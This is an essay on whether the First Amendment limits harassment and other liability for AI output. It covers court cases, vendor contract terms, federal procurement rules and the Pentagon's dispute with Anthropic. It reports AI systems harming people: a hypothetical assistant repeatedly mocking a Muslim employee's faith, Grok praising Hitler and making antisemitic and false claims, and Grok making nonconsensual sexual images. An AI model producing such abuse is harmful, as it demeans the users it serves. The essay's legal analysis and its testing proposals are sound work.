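In The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Amendment Limits on Workplace Harassment Liability*, law professor Eugene Volokh argues that workplace harassment law can penalise political opinions, religious remarks and jokes that the government could not punish anywhere else. He accepts liability for abuse directed at a particular unwilling person, and objects mainly to liability for speech that merely offends someone who comes across it. He first wrote about the problem as a student in 1992.

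He also argues that the law makes employers censor too much. An employer cannot tell in advance which remarks a jury will add together to find a hostile environment, so it is safest to ban them all, and the employer loses little because the speech is usually someone else's. In one of his examples, Penn State moved a print of Goya's *Naked Maja* out of a classroom after an instructor complained. Jack Balkin, another law professor, uses the term collateral censorship for cases where the law makes one party liable for another's speech and that party suppresses more than the law requires.

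AI tools make this problem worse because a filter applies to every reply at once, and the employer avoids the protests that employees may raise when it bans them from discussing a topic.

Deborah Epstein of Georgetown University replied to Volokh in a 1996 article, *Can a "Dumb Ass Woman" Achieve Equality in the Workplace?* She argued that harassing speech keeps women from working on equal terms, so the government has a strong enough reason to restrict it. She also thought critics exaggerated the chilling effect, since the law already protects stray remarks by requiring that conduct be severe or pervasive.

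Others defend harassment law by arguing that employees are a captive audience. The Supreme Court has sometimes let the government protect people from unwanted speech they cannot avoid, mostly in their homes. In *Robinson v. Jacksonville Shipyards* (1991), a Florida trial judge extended this reasoning to a female welder who worked among pictures of naked women. Volokh objects that people encounter offensive speech in many places they cannot easily leave, and that the Supreme Court has not treated workplaces like homes.

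The captive-audience argument applies better to a required AI tool than to most workplace speech. The handler cannot avoid the assistant, and nobody else loses a chance to speak if the assistant stops mentioning her faith. The argument justifies sparing her the jokes, but not stopping a willing colleague from discussing Islam with the same assistant.

### How courts have drawn the line

The Supreme Court has never directly decided how the First Amendment limits harassment law. It came closest in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), in which a teenager accused of burning a cross in a Black family's yard was charged under a city ban on symbols that aroused anger on the basis of race, religion or sex. The government may generally ban "fighting words", meaning insults likely to provoke a fight, but the Court struck down this ban because it singled out abuse on certain subjects. Justice Scalia added that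 Title VII could still reach sexually derogatory fighting words, because the statute targets discriminatory conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. This remark was not necessary to the decision, and fighting words are only a small part of what employees complain about. A year later, in *Harris*, the Court upheld a harassment claim based largely on words without discussing free speech.

Appeals courts have been more willing to acknowledge the conflict. In *DeAngelis v. El Paso Municipal Police Officers Association* (1995), a sergeant sued over a column in the police union's newsletter that mocked female officers. The Fifth Circuit overturned her jury award because four derogatory references to her in two and a half years were too few to support it. The court warned that when harassment claims rest on "pure expression", Title VII "steers into the territory of the First Amendment", but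 it did not need to decide whether the amendment protected the column.

In *Saxe v. State College Area School District* (2001), the Third Circuit struck down a school district's anti-harassment policy. Judge Alito, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that the First Amendment has no categorical exception for harassment. The policy covered far more than Title VII does, including remarks about a student's values, so the decision does not show that harassment law itself violates the First Amendment.

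*Rodriguez v. Maricopa County Community College District* (2010) is more useful to an employer. A mathematics professor emailed staff three times, praising Western civilisation and attacking multiculturalism, and Hispanic employees sued because the college had not disciplined him. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the college's leaders, and doubted that a professor's opinions on a public question, addressed to the whole college, could ever be unlawful harassment. The employees complained that their employer had tolerated offensive speech, as the insurance company would if it kept the assistant. But the decision relied heavily on academic freedom, which insurers cannot claim, and on the emails not being directed at particular people.

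In October 2025, New York magistrate judge Robert Lehrburger applied a similar distinction to Title VII. Leah Garrett, who chairs the Jewish Studies department at Hunter College, said that events on campus after the October 2023 attack on Israel had created a hostile environment. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Lehrburger separated speech on public matters "directed to the community at large" from targeted personal harassment. He relied on *Gartenberg v. Cooper Union*, an earlier case about Jewish students. The judge in that case set aside the protests, newspaper articles and flyers, but found that the remaining incidents were enough to support the claim, chiefly because protesters had banged on a library's doors while visibly Jewish students were inside, and because of antisemitic vandalism.

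Lehrburger's opinion was a recommendation that a district judge could reject, but its method is easy to apply to chat logs. A judge would first exclude replies that express general opinions on public questions, then decide whether the rest were severe or pervasive. In the handler's case, the judge would probably keep all dozen jokes because they were about her. If nine had been general comments on religion and politics, the remaining three would almost certainly be too few to meet the test.

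### The criticism of the warehouse music ruling

Lehrburger's distinction fits awkwardly with *Sharp*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that music played to a whole warehouse could be harassment. Harvey Silverglate criticises that decision in *A recent court ruling shows how anti-discrimination law threatens free speech*, published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organisation he co-founded. He argues that the songs targeted nobody and did not affect anyone's employment opportunities, that taste in music is subjective, and that millions of people love Eminem. He thinks the court should have focused on the men in the warehouse, who had allegedly made sexual gestures, yelled obscenities and shared pornographic videos.

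The music's popularity is a weak argument, because people who buy an album can choose when to play it, and the warehouse staff could not. Silverglate objects to a court making a manager turn the music off, but not to the manager deciding to do so, because he accepts that employers may forbid truly disruptive speech.

The Ninth Circuit did not address this fair concern. Songs are protected expression even if they contribute nothing to political debate, so a court that holds an employer liable for them needs a better reason than their vulgarity. The best reason is probably that the employer imposed the songs on people who could not leave. An employer that requires staff to use an AI assistant also imposes its output on them, but the free speech interest on the employer's side is much weaker, because nobody at the insurance company wanted the jokes, while somebody in the warehouse did want the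 songs.

### Whose speech an assistant's reply is

To raise a free speech defence, the company would normally have to show that a damages award restricts somebody's speech. If an assistant writes a joke that nobody wanted, it is hard to say whose speech the joke is.

In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, Volokh (2024) argues that AI output may be the vendor's speech because a developer chooses training data and adjusts the model to favour some answers over others, much as a publisher sets a newspaper's editorial direction. xAI describes its own work similarly in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado. The company gives the example of a developer from Oklahoma City who trains a model to name a local player as the best in basketball, and cites its own instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

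The weakness of this view is that a model also produces text its developer never intended. Volokh quotes the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that developers want a system that can output almost anything, so they are not trying to send a message of their own. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social networks, when she asked whether a company that lets AI remove "hateful" posts has made an expressive choice. Justice Alito, joined by two other justices, asked a similar question.

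A vendor that claims a model's output as its own speech will also find it harder to deny responsibility for that output. After Grok praised Hitler, xAI called the posts "horrific behavior" and said it had "refactored the entire system", according to Browning (2026). The company would struggle to defend Grok's answers as editorial judgments in one case after dismissing them as accidents in another. Techdirt reports that a Munich court has already held Google liable for false statements about two publishers in its AI search summaries because the summaries were Google's own content.

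The words might instead be the employer's speech. *AI & the First Amendment* (Coleman, 2026), a presentation for Kentucky legislators, lists businesses that deploy AI among those the amendment protects. Treating AI output as the employer's speech makes sense for a letter the insurance company sends to a policyholder, since the company adopts the text as its own, but makes little sense for a joke the company says it never wanted. In *Robinson* the shipyard also denied that it was expressing anything through the pictures, and the judge treated this as a reason to reject a free speech defence. The company would therefore have to choose between disowning the jokes and defending them as its opinions, and the second would badly damage its case before a jury.

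Volokh thinks the best case for protecting AI output rests on its users' right to read it and to use it in their own writing. In *AI And Free Speech*, a podcast with Bambauer, he compares AI output to communist propaganda from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for such mail before they could receive it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not decide whether foreign governments had any. Volokh also compares AI to a camera, which the government cannot freely ban because people use it to create their own speech.

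These rights would protect a handler who asked the assistant for arguments against Islam, but they do not help the company against a handler who asked it to move her calls and received an insult, because she is the reader and does not want to read the insult. Her colleagues may enjoy the assistant's jokes, but they have no constitutional right to a funny assistant at a private company, and they can use another chatbot at home.

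Finally, the output might be nobody's speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about the boy who killed himself after using a chatbot. It argued that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. The boy's mother also relied on a 1983 ruling about a talking cat called Blackie, whose owners had to buy a business licence before he could perform for money. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes the court's joke that "Blackie can clearly speak for himself," so it need not let his owners assert his rights.

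In May 2025 the trial judge in *Garcia*, Anne Conway, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output, the Free Speech Center reports. These positions are hard to reconcile, because users can have a free speech right to receive the output only if it is speech. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls that part of her order weird. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged a higher court to step in early, arguing that Conway had overlooked several groups with rights at stake. The case then settled without a definitive answer, according to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

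Jane Bambauer, Volokh's co-host, offers a better approach, which she credits to Justice Kagan's earlier academic work. She asks what harm the government is trying to prevent. If the harm comes from what the words communicate, she thinks the First Amendment applies, whoever or whatever wrote them. A law against AI output that criticised the president would be alarming even if no human wrote the output. On this approach, the handler's claim raises a free speech question because the jokes hurt her through their meaning. The handler could still win, for the same reasons as an employee whose colleague told the jokes.

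### What the rulings so far allow

Courts have given no definitive guidance on speech rights in AI output, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026). In July 2026 Google failed to get the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements its AI made about him dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over a First Amendment defence in a suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University.

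The First Amendment has long allowed liability for damaging falsehoods, so defamation suits show little about whether it allows liability for harassment. *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, lists incitement, true threats and obscenity as further exceptions. Most jokes about a user's religion fit none of these exceptions, so a court would have to justify liability by the jokes' effect on the user's working conditions.

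Defamation law offers a useful model for dealing with complaints. Public figures must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Volokh argues that an AI company could meet that test if somebody tells it about a particular falsehood and it takes no reasonable steps to prevent a repetition. Such a rule limits over-censoring because the company can wait for a complaint before it blocks anything. The negligence standard for harassment works similarly when the company had no earlier reason to know about the jokes.

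Bambauer worries that people could exploit even this rule by complaining about true statements to clean up their own records. An employee could similarly report a political answer as harassment because he disagrees with it. The company should check whether the answer was about him and whether he requested it before it changes the assistant for everyone.

### State laws on discrimination by AI

Colorado tried to regulate AI developers directly. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, including those about jobs and loans. The law exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Violations could cost $20,000 each.

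On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block the law before it took effect. It argued that Colorado was choosing which kinds of unequal treatment to condemn and forcing xAI to rewrite Grok's answers to match. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing instead that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by exempting diversity efforts and making companies prevent unintended disparities.

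The exemption is the law's weakest point, because it favours one side of a political argument. But xAI's free speech claim is less convincing for much of what the law covered. An employer that rejects applicants because of a model's score is making a decision about them, and a state can forbid discriminatory decisions even if someone expresses them in words. The claim would be much stronger if Colorado had applied the law to Grok's answers to political questions.

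No court has decided who is right. The state agreed not to enforce the law while the case was pending, and on 14 May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law requires transparency when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The lawsuit may have sped up the change, but the governor had already expressed reservations when he signed the original law.

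The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it then. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the freeze also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The freeze lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI does not have to request one until the state finishes its detailed rules. xAI had not made the request by mid-November.

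xAI has made free speech arguments against other state laws too, without success so far:

- *Minnesota* banned AI tools that make realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. In September 2026 a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.
- *California* requires developers to disclose what they use to train their models. A trial judge refused to block the law, and the case is now before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

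None of these laws would require a vendor to stop the jokes about Islam. Colorado's original law came closest, but it concerned decisions about people, and the handler's assistant makes no such decisions. A law that covered the jokes would have to regulate what a model says in conversation, and would face a much more serious First Amendment challenge.

### A ban on exposing staff to listed ideas

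Suppose that, after hearing from the handler's white colleague, a state forbids employers to make staff use any AI tool that promotes the idea of white privilege. Florida passed a similar law in 2022, which barred employers from making staff attend training that endorsed any of eight ideas about race, sex and national origin, such as the claim that a person is inherently racist because of his race. Employers could still discuss the ideas objectively.

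Honeyfund, a honeymoon gift registry company, wanted to hold such training and sued with two other businesses. In *Honeyfund.com v. Governor of Florida* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld an order blocking that part of the law. Florida argued that the law regulated conduct, because employers could still express the ideas at voluntary meetings. The court replied that officials could identify illegal mandatory meetings only by looking at what the speakers said. The law also punished endorsement of the listed ideas but not criticism of them, so it discriminated by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow.

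A ban on AI tools that promote listed ideas would probably fail for the same reasons. An employer that, like Honeyfund, wanted to promote those ideas could challenge the ban. The state might reply that most employers have no opinion about what an assistant says in a burglary letter, but the ban would still apply to those that do want to promote the ideas. *R.A.V.* is another obstacle, because the government generally cannot single out disfavoured viewpoints even within a kind of speech that it may ban altogether.

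The state would have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge with a law that let employees refuse any tool that volunteered opinions about politics or religion. Such a law would not take sides, but it would single out certain subjects, so the state would need a very strong reason for it. Employees' interest in avoiding unwanted lectures might be enough, but a court could answer that employers are free to have opinions too.

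Florida also argued that if its law was unconstitutional, so was Title VII. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed because Title VII is aimed at discrimination and affects speech only incidentally. That answer is incomplete when an employee's whole case consists of words, as the court in *DeAngelis* recognised. But Title VII does not list forbidden ideas, and a plaintiff must show that the words changed her working conditions. An employer can therefore promote a controversial idea without breaking the law, provided it does not use the idea to abuse its own staff.

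### Slurs, political claims and historical quotations

A slur aimed at the user is the easiest case for liability. If an AI assistant repeatedly calls a Black employee a racial slur while he writes letters, the insult is personal, he has not asked for it, and he cannot avoid it without neglecting his work. Even Volokh's narrower version of harassment law would probably cover it. The employer has no message of its own to defend, so a free speech defence should fail if the employee proves the other elements of his claim. But a state may still be unable to ban AI from writing slurs altogether. A novelist may need one for a character, and Volokh says a rule against racist AI output would look like an attempt to suppress a viewpoint.

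A contested political claim deserves much more protection. Suppose a Jewish employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the debate over Gaza, and the summary includes the accusation that Israel has committed genocide. He may find this deeply offensive, but he asked about a public controversy and the answer is not about him. Under Lehrburger's approach, a court should not count the summary when deciding whether his workplace was hostile.

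The result could change, even with the same words, if the assistant added the accusation to his expense reports but nobody else's. It would then be singling him out, and he could argue that it was harassing him because he is Jewish. His claim would be weaker if the assistant added the accusation to everyone's expense reports. Lehrburger's distinction between public debate and personal attacks does not fit that case neatly, because a reply that only one person reads is not addressed to the community at large, even if thousands of people receive the same one.

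An accurate historical quotation should almost never lead to liability by itself. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, which insurers used to justify refusing Black customers. An employee writing a history of the industry may need his exact words. An AI assistant that quotes the racist passages for her is reporting them, not applying them to her. But a colleague who asks the assistant for the worst passages every morning and sends them to her is harassing her, and the accuracy of the quotations doesn't excuse it.

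In practice, the danger to such quotations comes from filters, because a crude filter may not distinguish a quoted slur from an insult. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the company's ten million replies a year quotes offensive text for a good reason, and one in 100,000 is abusive. A filter that blocked both would stop 1,000 useful replies and 100 abusive ones. If each blocked quotation wasted five minutes of an employee's time, the company would lose about $4,200 a year, far less than the expected loss of $30,500 from ignoring the handler's complaint. A well-tested system prompt would cost even less, at $1,300, and might not block the quotations.

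A vendor that used the same filter for 1,000 such customers would block a million useful replies a year. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* warns that developers facing broad liability will restrict their models' output to avoid lawsuits. The historian at the insurance company could not use the First Amendment to get Hoffman's words back, because private companies would have decided to block them. She would have to persuade her employer to ask for a better filter or buy a different assistant.

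## What buyers can demand in contracts

The insurance company can ask a vendor for an assistant that never jokes about its users' religion, and for compensation if the assistant does. Whether it gets either depends on how much the vendor wants its business. Vendors' standard terms offer almost nothing like this. Even the Pentagon, with an agreement worth up to $200 million, could not make one developer drop two restrictions.

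### Standard business terms

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service are alike on most points that matter to the claims handler's employer. OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. Otherwise, both companies supply their models "as is" and do not promise that the output will be accurate or error-free, or that a model will not insult its users.

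Both companies make the customer responsible for checking that output is suitable before using it. This is reasonable for a letter to a policyholder, because the handler can delete a bad sentence before sending the letter. It doesn't protect handlers from the jokes that insult them, because they have to read the output to check it.

Both companies also indemnify paying customers against claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property. Microsoft makes a similar promise for its Copilot products if the customer leaves the built-in filters on. None of these promises covers a harassment claim by the customer's employee.

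OpenAI and Anthropic generally cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the insurance company pays $30 per user per month for 1,000 employees, its cap is $360,000. That is most of the $450,000 it would cost to fight and lose the handler's lawsuit under the earlier assumptions. At the same price, a firm with 60 employees would have a cap of $21,600, a small fraction of what a lost case could cost it. The cap therefore matters less to the larger company than the lack of any promise about how the tool will behave.

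Large customers often negotiate better terms, but those contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often vendors promise anything about a model's manner.

### Terms an employer could ask for

The contract needs a behavioural warranty, a promise about what the assistant will and will not do. A promise that the assistant "complies with all applicable laws" would not help much, because Title VII regulates the employer, not the software, and a single joke about Islam breaks no law. If the vendor has published rules for its models' conduct, the buyer could ask to have those rules count as part of the product's documentation under the contract. The vendor would probably object that the rules describe its aims, not its results.

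The buyer could also ask for the vendor's test results, broken down by type of user. But under the negligence standard, even unread results can count against the employer.

Buyers can demand notice of changes, because a model that passes a test in March may behave differently in April. Many vendors let programmers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, but ready-made assistants often change without the customer's agreement. The notice should cover changes to system prompts as well as new models. Grok's antisemitic posts followed a change to its instructions, not a new model, so a clause limited to new models would not have required notice.

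Control of settings is the easiest thing to request, since many business products already offer some of it. The insurance company would want to write its own system prompt, switch off the notes the assistant keeps about users, and return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. It would also want a right of audit. Vendors commonly give business customers independent reports on data security, but these do not cover whether a model's output insults people. The simplest audit right would let the company run its own tests and see the vendor's records of similar complaints.

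If the vendor rents its model, the buyer should ask it to obtain matching promises from the developer. Lawyers call these flow-down terms.

### A sample clause and how to prove a breach

A short clause on abusive replies might read:

> The assistant must not insult, mock or joke about a user's race, religion, sex or other protected characteristic unless the user asks it to. The Supplier is in breach if more than five of 10,000 replies break this rule in the Schedule 1 test. The Customer may run the test separately for each group of users listed in that schedule. After a breach, the Supplier has 30 days to pass the same test. If it fails, the Customer may end this agreement, and the Supplier must refund prepaid fees and pay the reasonable cost of moving to another product.

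To prove a breach, the insurance company would take these steps:

1. It sets up a test account that copies the handler's, with a similar name, calendar and saved notes, on the version of the assistant that staff use.
2. It sends 10,000 ordinary office requests of the kinds listed in the schedule, at a cost of about $100.
3. A second model flags replies that might break the rule, and two people read the flagged ones and decide.
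4. The company repeats the test without its own system prompt. If the remarks disappear, its own instructions probably caused them, and the vendor has a good defence.

The handler received about one offensive remark in every 140 replies. At that rate, the test should find about 71, and even if the second model missed half of them, the total would be far above the limit of five. The limit also protects a vendor whose product rarely produces such remarks. If the true rate is one in 10,000 replies, the product would fail by chance only about once in 1,700 tests. If the rate is one in 1,000, it would fail 93% of the time.

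The company needs to test each group separately. If only its ten Muslim employees receive the jokes, all at the handler's rate, the average across all 1,000 staff is about one joke in 14,000 requests. A test on a random sample of 10,000 requests would find no jokes about half the time, and would almost never find the six needed to prove a breach. The company should also write new requests for each test, because a vendor that knows the wording could fix the tool's answers to those requests and leave the fault in place elsewhere.

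The 30 days belong to the vendor. The employer must still protect the handler in the meantime.

### Making the vendor pay for a lawsuit

An employer that loses a discrimination case over its use of an AI tool might want the vendor to reimburse it. Without a contract term requiring this, the employer would probably be unable to recover the money. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), an airline that had paid its female cabin staff less than men wanted its unions to share the liability because they had agreed to the pay scales. The Supreme Court held that federal discrimination law gives an employer no right to such a contribution.

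Some courts may not enforce even an express indemnity. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton* (2010), a developer of apartment buildings settled a disability discrimination case and then sued its architect for the cost. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim because a developer that can pass on the whole bill has less reason to obey the law. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM* (2017), however, the Ninth Circuit let the city enforce a contractor's promise to cover losses from a bus station that did not properly serve wheelchair users. Neither case involved Title VII. An employer would be safer with a term that makes the vendor pay for its own breach, like the one in the sample clause, than with one that covers every discrimination claim.

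Crowther accepts that employers may try to recover such losses by contract, but sees no clear reason for suppliers to agree. They might agree for a higher price. Suppose that each year one customer in 20 has an employee in the handler's position and ignores her, at an expected cost of $30,500. The average cost is then $1,525 per customer, or about 0.4% of a $360,000 contract, which a vendor could add to its price. The vendor would probably worry more that one faulty update could produce claims from all its customers in the same week. It would also want the indemnity to exclude employers that ignore complaints, which are the employers most likely to lose in court.

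A right to end the contract may be worth more than an indemnity. If correcting the model costs the vendor $1 million and half of each customer's fee is profit, losing six customers of this size for a year would cost the vendor more than the correction. But replacing the assistant would cost the insurance company about $300,000, so the vendor may not believe a threat to leave. The last sentence of the sample clause makes the threat credible by making the vendor pay that cost.

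### Federal rules against "woke AI"

The US government has already put terms about a model's values into its purchasing rules. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

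That last exception is wide, because the order lets a vendor meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A vendor could therefore keep a contested instruction by disclosing it. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the breach in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a vendor shows compliance mainly through documents. Every agency buying a language model must ask for four things:

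- the policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, details of filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

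Agencies should describe these requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If a vendor lies about compliance, the wording may also make it liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. The memo does not cover national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. The second criticism is fair, because agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable.

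These rules would do little for a federal employee who received the claims handler's jokes. The rule on factual answers would not cover a joke about Friday prayers, and the ban on encoding partisan judgments covers only what a developer does intentionally. The order also gives nobody a right to sue. A complaint through the reporting channel might still help if the vendor reads it.

From 1965 until Trump revoked it in January 2025, Executive Order 11246 forbade most federal contractors to discriminate in employment and let the Labor Department audit them without waiting for a complaint. Title VII still covers these employers, but auditors can no longer use the order to examine how they treat their staff, including through software.

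### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, has tried to turn the policy into a standard contract clause. In March 2026 it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for all its contracts for AI capabilities. The clause would have overridden the seller's commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), and let the government use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA postponed the clause later that month and allowed more time for comments, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

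A revised draft followed on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a narrower licence, limited to the work in the contract, and an exception for AI that is incidental to the purchase. GSA removed the reference to DEI but kept the demand for neutrality. It also specified where a contractor must not intentionally embed partisan judgments, including in the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The clause was still a proposal when the comment period ended on 3 August.

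The federal terms go much further than the published commercial ones:

| Subject | Typical published business terms | Federal order and June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No specific promise about tone or values | Truthful and politically neutral |
| Proof | Whatever the vendor publishes | Documents on request |
| Changes | Varies by product | 30 days' notice of planned material changes |
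| Faults | No duty to report abusive replies | Report known breaches within 72 hours |
| Ending the contract | Customer bears the cost of moving | Vendor pays for removal if it fails to correct a breach |

A private buyer could copy most of the terms in the right-hand column and replace political neutrality with a rule against abuse. The deadlines would still be too long for a sudden failure. Grok's worst episode lasted about 16 hours, so a vendor could report a similar one within 72 hours and still be too late to help anyone who had read the posts.

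### Grok in federal offices

Grok is the obvious test of whether the government applies its own principles. In July 2025, days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three other developers. Wired reported in August that GSA, which handles purchasing for civilian agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned deal after the posts, and that the White House then told officials to put it back. In September, GSA announced that each agency could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents.

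Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's agreement. A coalition including the consumer group Public Citizen asked OMB to keep Grok out of government, arguing that a chatbot with its record of false and antisemitic answers could not meet the order's standards. Advocacy groups asked again in early 2026, after Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent.

The coalition had a strong argument on truth-seeking, since Grok had made false claims about Jews in answer to users' questions. Neutrality is harder to judge. xAI had told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, which looks like an intentional ideological instruction, but xAI also published its system prompts, and the order lets vendors comply through disclosure. If Wired's account is right, the episode shows that a vendor can lose a sale over abusive output, but that the loss may not last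 if the buyer has political reasons to forgive the vendor.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tested a buyer's power much harder when it tried to change Anthropic's terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who is also hearing the Workday case, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, later in a special version called Claude Gov. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

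In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. It said it kept the restriction on autonomous killing because Claude was not reliable enough, and the one on surveillance because existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

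On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

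Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, but it did not concede. The government still wanted its products. By April, officials were discussing cooperation on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying it, according to news reports. Neither side could dictate terms because each had something the other needed.

A smaller episode in the same ruling is closer to the insurance company's position. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its resellers to make the model usable for public health work, without threats from either side. The vendor had no principle at stake. Vendors are likely to resist only when a customer asks them to abandon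 something they care about, and a request to stop jokes about Islam would not do that.

### Two rulings on the designation

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
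| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No constitutional violation |
| Result | Government may not enforce the measures | Exclusion stands |

Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the memo justifying the designation cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The Pentagon first claimed that the company could disable Claude during a battle, but it could not show how, and then argued instead that a future version might contain something harmful. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that Lin barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

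The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas reasoned that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. The majority also found no breach of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

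The majority's approach makes sense for a buyer who must rely on a supplier in wartime, and courts usually defer to the military on such questions. But the approach is hard to limit to one company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than the others. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might make them a risk. Lin's findings on motive are also hard to dismiss because they rest on the officials' own words.

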